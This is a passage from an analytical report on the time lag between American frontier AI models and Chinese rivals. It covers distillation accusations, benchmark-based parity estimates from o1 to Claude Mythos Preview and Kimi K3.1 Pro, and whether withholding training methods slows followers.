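The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab gained. DeepSeek had 150,000 to Alibaba's millions, but Qin's group matched o1-preview on AIME with only tens of thousands of samples. If the exchanges were used to grade answers during reinforcement learning, 150,000 would run out quickly. DeepSeek's run on a 32-billion-parameter model used 512 answers per update, so at one exchange per grade they would last for 293 updates, and such training can take thousands. They would be more useful for training a separate reward model, since OpenAI had trained InstructGPT's with rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

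### The Chinese replies

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three firms in Anthropic's February announcement had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a Chinese state newspaper either. It instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

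The Chinese government replied to the security agencies the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

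The argument that everyone distils is true but incomplete. Anthropic and the agencies both accept that distillation is a legitimate method, and labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fudan University points out that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early American chatbots, also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. It adds that Anthropic agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. It also cites Composer 2, which the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this example is weaker because Moonshot had released that model's weights for others to download.

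The dispute is about how the companies got access. The Americans allege that they used false accounts to get round a ban and broke the terms of service, and the ministries' general defence of distillation does not address those allegations. It is less clear whether this was also theft. Fudan University says there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that treating outputs as trade secrets would be legally novel.

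### Did DeepSeek train R1 on American models?

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek has distilled American models since at least late 2024 to make training data for its own models, including R1. They list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025". The claim about R1 matters more than the others because R1 is the best evidence that a Chinese lab could work out a closed method for itself.

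Eight of the 12 came out after R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 that February, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews followed in the spring. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The last three also came out after the agencies' own end date of mid-2025. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were definitely available before R1. The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the names of any OpenAI products. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, but OpenAI did not release a "nano" model until April 2025.

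The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025 and an updated R1 in May, and kept improving V3 for the rest of the year. If so, most of the list makes sense, but it is evidence about the later versions rather than the model that matched o1 in January.

The list of models does not include o1, o1-preview or o1-mini, the only American models on sale in 2024 whose outputs could have trained R1 to reason at length. GPT-4o solved only about a tenth of the AIME problems, so imitating it could not have produced a model that solved almost 80%. Imitating GPT-4o could have helped with other tasks, and the agencies' list of what DeepSeek extracted includes legal tasks, question answering and creative writing. These are closer to the ordinary chatbot training used for V3 and the last stages of R1 than to competition mathematics.

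The omission does not clear DeepSeek, since agencies often leave things out of public documents to protect their sources. DeepSeek was also already under suspicion. Just Security says that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither claim identifies which OpenAI model supplied the data or which DeepSeek model used it. Still, the agencies published no proof that DeepSeek had copied o1, though that would have been the most damaging item they could have published.

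DeepSeek denies copying o1's reasoning. It told Nature's reviewers of the R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. In the paper, DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add answers from OpenAI models in the final phase of pretraining V3's base model, though some of the web pages it used contained them. Its description of its own data deserves some suspicion, but other groups have used the published method successfully, which supports its account. DeepSeek probably did train on outputs from American models at some point, at least by 2025, but it probably did not need them to discover how to train a reasoning model.

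The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is a poor measure of what V3 cost to develop, since it covers only chip rental for the final training run. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

The agencies say that distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" but don't say how many months it saves. Just Security says that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model, and that the benefit probably depends on the skill being distilled and how well the lab can use the data.

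Epoch AI has made the most careful independent estimate of how much computing power distillation saves. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. On MATH, the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs did as well as models with several orders of magnitude more pretraining. On GPQA, they matched models with only several times more. The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI also looked at OpenAI's small models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small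 models do worse on tests of knowledge.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but probably does not close it. The amount of data is not the main obstacle. Distilling R1 takes about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. Lambert thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But he argues that distillation can't fully account for reasoning models, because they usually need large-scale reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own attempts.

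The history of the lag also suggests that outputs alone are not enough. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4's outputs throughout the 14 months that Chinese labs took to match it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, puts the gap between the two countries' best models at about three ECI points in January 2025 and about nine in November. If distillation were the main thing closing the gap, the gap should have kept shrinking as the alleged campaigns grew. But American labs may have sped up, and the gap might have been even wider without distillation. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own progress from its gains from distillation.

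Chinese labs also have strengths that they could not have copied from a closed model's outputs. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, credits them with finding much more efficient ways to compute attention, the network component that relates each token to the others (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Answers from Claude or GPT-4 contain no instructions for designing such a component. DeepSeek used its own efficient attention design in V2, the model that matched GPT-4 with a twentieth of the training computation. Distillation better explains quick gains from post-training in areas such as coding and the use of software tools, which most of the exchanges in Anthropic's table also targeted.

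American labs are now trying to make those gains harder to get. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of requests, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. Labs could also keep their strongest models off general sale, which would stop followers from buying the outputs, but every legitimate customer would lose access too.

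## From o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek and Moonshot took 130 days to match the mathematics scores that OpenAI had published for o1. Chinese labs have since taken from about four and a half to thirteen months to match later American models on general measures. No Chinese model is known to have matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Two months later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength, on general sale. Comparing how long rivals take to match each model offers a rough test of whether they catch up faster when they can buy a model's outputs.

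### o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI had found no Chinese model with a higher score on the ECI. On the scores that Epoch AI re-estimated in 2026, the first Chinese model to pass o3 was probably Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though its lead was less than a point (148.22 to 147.27). It came out on 27 January 2026, 403 days after o3's announcement and 286 days after its release. Under the one-point rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 had already matched o3 on 1 December 2025, 346 days after the announcement and 229 days after the release.

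Counting from the December announcement may overstate how long Chinese labs took to match o3, because Epoch AI scored the version that OpenAI released in April. If OpenAI improved the model during those four months, the version it announced was weaker than the one Epoch AI scored.

Even 229 days is much longer than the 130 days for o1, but the o1 figure covers only competition mathematics. On the ECI, the first Chinese model to match o1 was probably the updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. The table applies the one-point rule to Epoch AI's 2026 scores.

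| American model | ECI | First Chinese match | ECI | Days from announcement | Days from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.83 | DeepSeek-R1, updated 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | 258 | 174 |
| o3 | 147.27 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 146.46 | 346 | 229 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 31 March 2026 | 149.08 | 236 | 236 |

Chinese labs took four months to reproduce one new skill. Matching the models in general took longer: a little under six months from release for o1, and between seven and eight for o3 and GPT-5.

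The research firm SemiAnalysis has described a pattern that would explain this. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). At the start of each era, a closed lab jumps ahead with a new kind of ability, and the other labs work out what it did and close the gap. The paper finds that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous era to catch up with the first closed model. Because this result concerns only the model that opened each era, it does not imply that a later model such as o3, which improved on an existing approach, has become easier to match. The result also includes American open models such as Meta's Llama 2.

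### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. It published a system card with test results, so rivals could see how good the model was, but they had few of its outputs to train on. The blogger scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the system card shows Anthropic's employees had access from 24 February, though perhaps not to the same version. Anthropic may therefore have had the model for six weeks before its rivals heard of it.

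Mythos Preview had no ECI score when scaling01 wrote in July, because Anthropic had published only a score on its own version of the index. The blogger converted that score to an ECI of about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Two other people converted it to 161 and 161.5. Their agreement adds little confidence, since all three started from the same Anthropic score.

In July, the best Chinese model was Kimi K3, for which scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from the test results then available, 5.5 points below Mythos Preview. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On that basis, K3 could complete tasks about half as long as Mythos Preview could.

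scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and predicted that a Chinese model would reach 161 around 7 March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The 90% band around the trend runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's trend alone gives 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after the announcement. These forecasts are fragile, since the same method predicts that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on another popular index but never on the ECI.

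### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026. It has an ECI of 160, and scaling01 suspects that Anthropic made it by distilling Mythos Preview into a smaller model and adding safety training. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days later, on 16 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the first open-weight model with more than the 1.8 trillion that leaks had attributed to GPT-4.

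Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had shaken an American belief that China was six to 12 months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". K3 came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which then combined nine tests, slightly behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) noted that these rankings excluded Mythos because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

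K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot reported, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the tests measured vision or agent skills, and scaling01 found no hacking tests and no serious mathematics tests among the 35. Outside evaluators found that K3's results varied widely by subject.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end web code (rating from users' votes) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
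| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert-level mathematics) | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| ExploitBench (attacks that ran the attacker's code) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones (steps completed in a simulated attack) | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The first two rows come from The Decoder, which reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the front-end ranking. It led Fable 5 by a modest 48 points, which under the usual formula for such ratings means that voters would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. K3's mathematics score was less than half the best American result.

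The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government evaluators. The first test, ExploitBench, used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gave credit for each stage in turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight hacking model in June. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models finished it in six and seven.

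K3 matched Fable 5 within 37 days at making web pages, but had not matched the leading American models at hard mathematics or hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computation spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete practical jobs by typing commands, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test has 66 tasks, so the 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 is less than one task.

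K3.1 Pro also passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, a general measure. Artificial Analysis designed the index to put models released years apart on one scale, as the ECI does. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to measure how far each open-weight model lagged behind closed models in time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Fable 5.1, released around 1 September, so Fable 5 must have scored lower. Fable 5 had been on sale for 136 days when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and 148 days when the weights came out.

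The earlier K3 had not caught up with Fable 5 on this index. Raschka puts K3's lag at 95 days when its weights came out in late July. That points to a closed model from about 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

The parity lag behind Fable 5 was thus almost the same as the 130 days for o1's mathematics scores. DeepSeek-R1 was also 130 days behind at its release by Raschka's method, so a change of index does not explain K3.1 Pro's short lag. This is the strongest case for the four-month lag having held, but one index is weak evidence, especially after K3's uneven results in July.

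### Why the 2026 measures disagree

Published estimates of the lag in 2026 range from five weeks to eight months. The table includes CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 from May.

| Measure | Follower | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best open-weight models | January to May, average | 4 months, or 6 if the score must be higher |
| CAISI's own tests | DeepSeek V4 | May | About 8 months |
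| scaling01, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | July | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, estimated ECI | Kimi K3 | July | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3 | Late July | 95 days |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 64 days |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in models and dates. CAISI's figure of eight months is for a model from April, which was weaker than both K3 and K3.1 Pro. Raschka's figures of 64 and 93 days are for the same model with the same score, but use dates 29 days apart.

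The choice of tests explains more of the difference between lag estimates. In July, scaling01 measured K3 on two indexes within days of its launch and got lags of about one and a half months and about five months. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was good at both. scaling01 first predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's score on that index. The estimate fell to 155.5 once results arrived from a wider set of tests, including FrontierMath. The drop is within the prediction's error, but its direction is consistent with K3 being strongest on the popular tests.

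Artificial Analysis then revised the Intelligence Index in late October. Before the revision, K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that its release would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) noted that it had passed GPT-6 Astra. By early December, K3.1 Pro was twelfth. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) gives its new score as 47, compared with 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

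K3.1 Pro had not become worse in six weeks, but the revised index contains harder scientific and software tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Artificial Analysis gives only 10% of the weight to Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which K3.1 Pro had nearly tied with Opus 5.5. Newer American models had also come out, including Fable 5.2. 祁 thinks the new tests expose real weaknesses that the old ones missed, which is plausible because open-weight models had already shown longer lags on private tests than on public ones.

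An 18-point gap can be consistent with Raschka's figure of three months because American labs were releasing strong models so quickly. Many of the 11 models that scored above the twelfth-place model were only weeks old. 祁 also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, a three-month lag means nearly twice as large a gap in capability as it used to.

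The measured lag also depends on which closed model the count starts from. Raschka counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower. For K3.1 Pro, that is Fable 5.1, which gives a lag of 64 days. Counting from the best model that K3.1 Pro had clearly passed would give a longer lag, up to 148 days if that model was Fable 5. scaling01 therefore reports a range, with one end set by the closest American model above the follower and the other by the closest one below.

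Finally, Raschka counts only publicly available models. If Mythos Preview would have scored 337 or more on the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro was 211 days behind when its weights came out, not 64. The ECI estimates, which put Mythos Preview about one point above Fable 5, can't be used to determine whether it would have reached that score. The judgements of K3 in July had the same problem. scaling01 presumed then that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which they released in September.

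The lags are therefore shortest for popular tasks and for models on public sale. A reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability in late 2026 is three to six months, and the revised Intelligence Index suggests the upper half of that range. Chinese models were probably further behind in hard mathematics and hacking.

### The restricted model and the one on sale

If buying a model's outputs helps Chinese labs catch up, they should match Fable 5 sooner after its release than they match Mythos Preview after its announcement. The dates so far fit this prediction. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index 136 days after Fable 5's release. As of 3 December, 240 days after Mythos Preview was announced, no Chinese model was known to have matched it.

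This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the two models are similar in general ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5, so any follower that reached their common level would lag Mythos Preview by about two months more than it lagged Fable 5, even if outputs made no difference. If someone tested K3.1 Pro tomorrow and found it level with both, it would be 199 days behind Mythos Preview and 136 behind Fable 5, and the whole difference would come from the starting dates.

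The restriction also didn't keep rivals from getting outputs of similar quality for long. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its ECI of 159.35 was only slightly below the estimate for Mythos Preview, and any lab could buy its outputs. From June, 63 days after the announcement, labs could also try to get outputs from Fable 5. Both periods are too short to show whether the restriction slowed Chinese labs, which took at least 174 days from release to match each of o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the ECI.

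Computing power is another confound. Mythos Preview is rumoured to have ten trillion parameters, over three times as many as K3. If that is true, a Chinese lab might lack the chips to train a rival even with unlimited access to Mythos Preview's answers. 祁 argues that the chip shortage also affects post-training, because reinforcement learning for agents requires a model to attempt long tasks repeatedly.

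Hacking would be the most natural skill for comparing followers with Mythos Preview, but K3.1 Pro is unsuitable for that comparison. Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so a low score would not show whether Moonshot was unable to match American models or had chosen not to.

K3's results offer a slightly better comparison, because customers can buy some kinds of output more easily than others. Two of the results are what one would expect if outputs matter. K3 was excellent at web pages, which anyone could ask Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to make. It was poor at attacks, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with those, which UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off for their tests. But K3 was also far behind in mathematics, even though American models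 answer mathematics questions for any customer, so access to outputs cannot be the only explanation for its strengths and weaknesses.

Timing limits how much Fable 5 itself could have contributed to K3. American security agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, but Moonshot had at most 37 days between the two launches to collect and use them. That could be enough for some fine-tuning near the end of training, but not for pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had another three months and was working only on post-training, where such outputs are most useful.

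佘 draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that K3.1 Pro disproves the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved K3 after American labs had strengthened their defences. That is a fair reply to the most extreme version of the claim, but it doesn't show how much Moonshot gained from distillation. The company could have gathered outputs before then, and it also used far more computation for reinforcement learning.

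## Whether withholding methods slows followers

Moonshot may have improved Kimi K3 through its own research, more computing power, the use of American models' outputs, or a combination of these, and one release is not enough to tell which mattered most. Comparing all the cases helps because they differ in how much the developer disclosed and how much the followers already had.

### The cases side by side

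The followers in this table are Chinese, except for some early copies of R1. A dash means the model improved on an existing kind of product, so there was no first reply whose delay could be measured.

| Model | Disclosed | Already public | Followers' starting point | Compute needed | Access to outputs | First-reply lag | Parity lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Design, settings, data mix | Transformer design | No large base model | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | Restricted online service | 6 months | 16 or 26 months |
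| ChatGPT | Outline of post-training | InstructGPT recipe | Base models on GPT-3's scale | 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations (speculative) | Free chat window | 82 days | 337 days |
| GPT-4 | Scores, a scaling curve | InstructGPT recipe, mixtures of experts | Base models on GPT-3's scale | 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations | On sale | – | 420 days |
| o1 | General method, two graphs, eight chains of thought | STaR, step-level rewards, GRPO | Strong base models | About 5% on top of a base model | Answers on sale, reasoning hidden | 65 days | 130 days in mathematics, 258 in general |
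| DeepSeek-R1 | Weights, most of the method | GRPO, o1's results | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models | Far less than a base model | Free, with reasoning | Weeks | 56 days, for a 32-billion-parameter version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test results | R1's recipe | Strong reasoning models | Not published | Selected organisations | – | No known match after 240 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Test results | R1's recipe | Strong reasoning models | Not published | On sale | – | 136 days |

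The time Chinese labs took to match each OpenAI model does not correspond to how much OpenAI disclosed about it. They took longest to match GPT-3, the model OpenAI documented most thoroughly. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained either GPT-4 or o1, yet Chinese labs took more than three times as long to match GPT-4 as o1.

The lags fit better with how much more computation was needed than the followers had already used. GPT-3 used about 450 times as much computation as CPM, the first Chinese reply, and parity took 16 to 26 months. GPT-4 used 68 times as much as GLM-130B and took 14 months to match, while the base model behind ChatGPT used perhaps eight times as much as GLM-130B and ChatGPT took 11 months to match. DeepSeek's reasoning training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as its existing base model, and the lag was four months. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but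 practice alone cannot explain the order, since GPT-4 came after ChatGPT and took longer to match.

### The argument that seeing is enough

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom explains that an adversary may have countless possible routes to a goal, so merely drawing attention to a few promising ones can help by shortening the search. In mid-2024, an AI lab could have put its spare researchers on larger base models, new architectures, better data or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had published GRPO and others had published STaR, but hundreds of other groups had published ideas that went nowhere. The launch of o1 showed labs which published ideas were worth pursuing.

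Bostrom adds that concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. OpenAI may have made this mistake with o1 by charging for chains of thought that it hid, which showed rivals what kind of text to try to produce.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made a similar argument from the follower's side in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's own advantage was its team, whose members build up know-how that a competitor cannot download. But he accepted that catching up takes time. When the interviewer suggested that technology has no secrets, he answered that "replication requires time and cost", and gave Nvidia's chips as an example of a product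 that is easy to copy in theory but well protected in practice.

A leader that keeps making discoveries can stay ahead even if each secret soon gets out. Liang seems to accept this. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, leaked minutes of his July 2026 meeting with investors suggest that he expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, while China drove down the price.

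The cases only partly support this argument, because in each one followers knew something about the method as well as that the result was possible. OpenAI said at launch that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning, and it had published most of ChatGPT's method before releasing it. The cases show that a capable lab can get a long way towards matching a model from a demonstration and a one-sentence description of the method, but not how far it would get from the demonstration alone.

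### The argument that methods matter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for much tighter secrecy a month before Liang's interview. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that stealing American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He assumed that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year, so two years of secrets would be worth a tenfold increase in computing power. He thought open models had kept up because labs used to publish nearly everything, and he expected the gaps to widen now that labs had stopped.

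Liang's figures support part of this. Liang, the founder of a lab short of chips, estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training, and another to inefficient use of data. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a fourfold gap is about 14 months of progress. Both numbers are rough, and some of the gap surely reflected experience rather than secrets.

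When labs withhold their methods, followers also spend time on the wrong approaches, such as the tree search and step-by-step graders that both academic groups and DeepSeek tried. Even a correct description can leave out important details, as ByteDance found with DeepSeek's description of R1.

Secrecy may also force followers to advance in larger steps. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation races in which only some participants can see the current best solution. Those who can see it make small improvements to it, while the others need a larger leap to surpass it. The model fits DAPO, whose developers improved R1's published method one change at a time. It fits o1 less well, because DeepSeek needed only to equal a published score, and it did so with a simpler method than outsiders had imagined.

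The history of o1 is evidence against Aschenbrenner's largest claim. He named reinforcement learning as one of the breakthroughs that American labs most needed to protect, and expected a lead of years if they succeeded. DeepSeek and Moonshot published working methods seven months later. DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest that it did not have OpenAI's recipe, so poor security at American labs probably does not explain its speed. Keeping a method secret cannot give a lab a lead of years if a competent rival can rediscover it in a few months. Other secrets, such as how a lab filters its pretraining data, may be much harder to rediscover.

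His best example of successful secrecy is quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though he had heard that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. Unlike trading firms, however, AI companies normally sell their rivals the product of their methods and publish how well those methods work on standard tests.

### Splitting a lag into stages

The two arguments are easier to reconcile after dividing the lag into the things a follower has to do:

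parity lag = noticing + deciding + finding the method + building + training

To match a capability, a follower has to notice that it exists, decide to commit people and chips to it, find the method, and build the system. Finding the method includes failed experiments. Building covers the software, practice problems and graders, along with a base model if the lab has none good enough. A demonstration shortens the first two stages, and publishing the method shortens the third.

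If withholding a method lengthens only the search for it, publishing o1's recipe at launch could have saved DeepSeek, at most, the days out of the 130 that it did not spend on other stages. The final training runs took just under 12 days, so the limit is about 118 days. Any days DeepSeek spent on deciding, preparing problems or testing lower it further.

The base model probably lowers it much further. DeepSeek released V3 on day 105. Suppose that V3-Base had been ready x days earlier. With OpenAI's recipe in hand, DeepSeek could have started the reasoning runs on day 105 − x and finished on about day 117 − x. The recipe would then have saved

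130 − (117 − x) = 13 + x days

If the base model was ready between two and six weeks before V3's release, the saving is about four to eight weeks. DeepSeek could search for the method while the base model was still in training, so some of the search added no delay.

Withholding methods can slow more than the search. A research director who can read a rival's recipe may commit to it sooner, and missing details slow down building. The 118-day limit allows for both effects because it excludes only the final training. Poorly chosen settings could also have lengthened that training, so the strict limit is the full 130 days.

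DeepSeek may also have started before o1's launch, since it already had GRPO and may already have tried rewards for correct answers on a small model. If so, the 130 days cover only the end of its search, and a lab starting from nothing would have needed longer. The limit would not rise, because a recipe published on 12 September could not have saved any time before that date. The same caution applies to newer models. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on more than half of Moonshot's tests, but scaling01 notes that OpenAI had launched Sol only seven days earlier, so Moonshot must have been working on those skills already.

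The limit also doesn't cover secrecy before the launch. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first appears inside a company and when the company announces it. If that was true of o1, OpenAI's total gain from secrecy was those three to nine months plus whatever it gained after the September launch.

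Without DeepSeek's help, weaker labs would probably have been delayed far longer than DeepSeek was. Most academic attempts to reproduce o1 had not come close by the time DeepSeek published its method, and its paper ended their search. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their methods secret, university groups might still have been testing tree search a year later. When several companies know a method, withholding it slows other labs only until one of those companies publishes it.

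### Why a small leak can matter over time

A single demonstration is a poor guide to what secrecy does over several years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a useful model of the longer run. It divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If both sides' own research proceeds at a constant speed, which is simpler than the paper's version, the gap G changes at the rate

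dG/dt = v − u − δG

where v is the leader's speed and u is the speed the follower would manage alone. The gap stops changing when it reaches (v − u)/δ.

Suppose the leader gains 1.5 ECI points a month, roughly the historical rate. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the follower could gain one point a month alone and that diffusion closes 5% of the gap each month. The gap then settles at 0.5/0.05, or ten points, which is a lag of a little under seven months at the leader's speed. If the leader halved diffusion to 2.5%, the gap would eventually double to 20 points, but the first half of that increase would take about 28 months. A lab that tightened its security today might therefore see little benefit for some time.

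In this model, secrecy about methods can matter more than the o1 case suggests, because it slows the spread of every small improvement as well as the famous ones. But δ also includes what followers learn from purchased outputs, departing staff and shared suppliers, and withholding a paper does not affect those channels.

### Staff, gossip and shared suppliers

Researchers who change employers take much of their knowledge of a lab's methods with them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information but cannot stop people from using their general skills in their next job. It reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

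This channel is better documented among American companies than between the United States and China. Liang said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had returned from overseas, so returning staff cannot explain the first Chinese match for GPT-4. Epoch AI says that most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Beijing has extended travel restrictions on AI staff from DeepSeek to other private companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The restrictions may keep Chinese know-how at home, but they also give Chinese researchers fewer chances to hear about know-how from elsewhere, which may narrow the channel further.

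Ideas can also spread through conversation. Aschenbrenner wrote that anyone who wanted the labs' secrets could go to a party in San Francisco, and that articles and rumours there claimed to describe various labs' advances in detail. He thought only dozens of people needed to know how to implement a breakthrough, although many more would know the basic idea. Gossip should therefore spread the idea much more easily than the details of implementing it. The leaks about GPT-4 and Q* fit this pattern, since they gave rivals an outline but not enough to train a copy.

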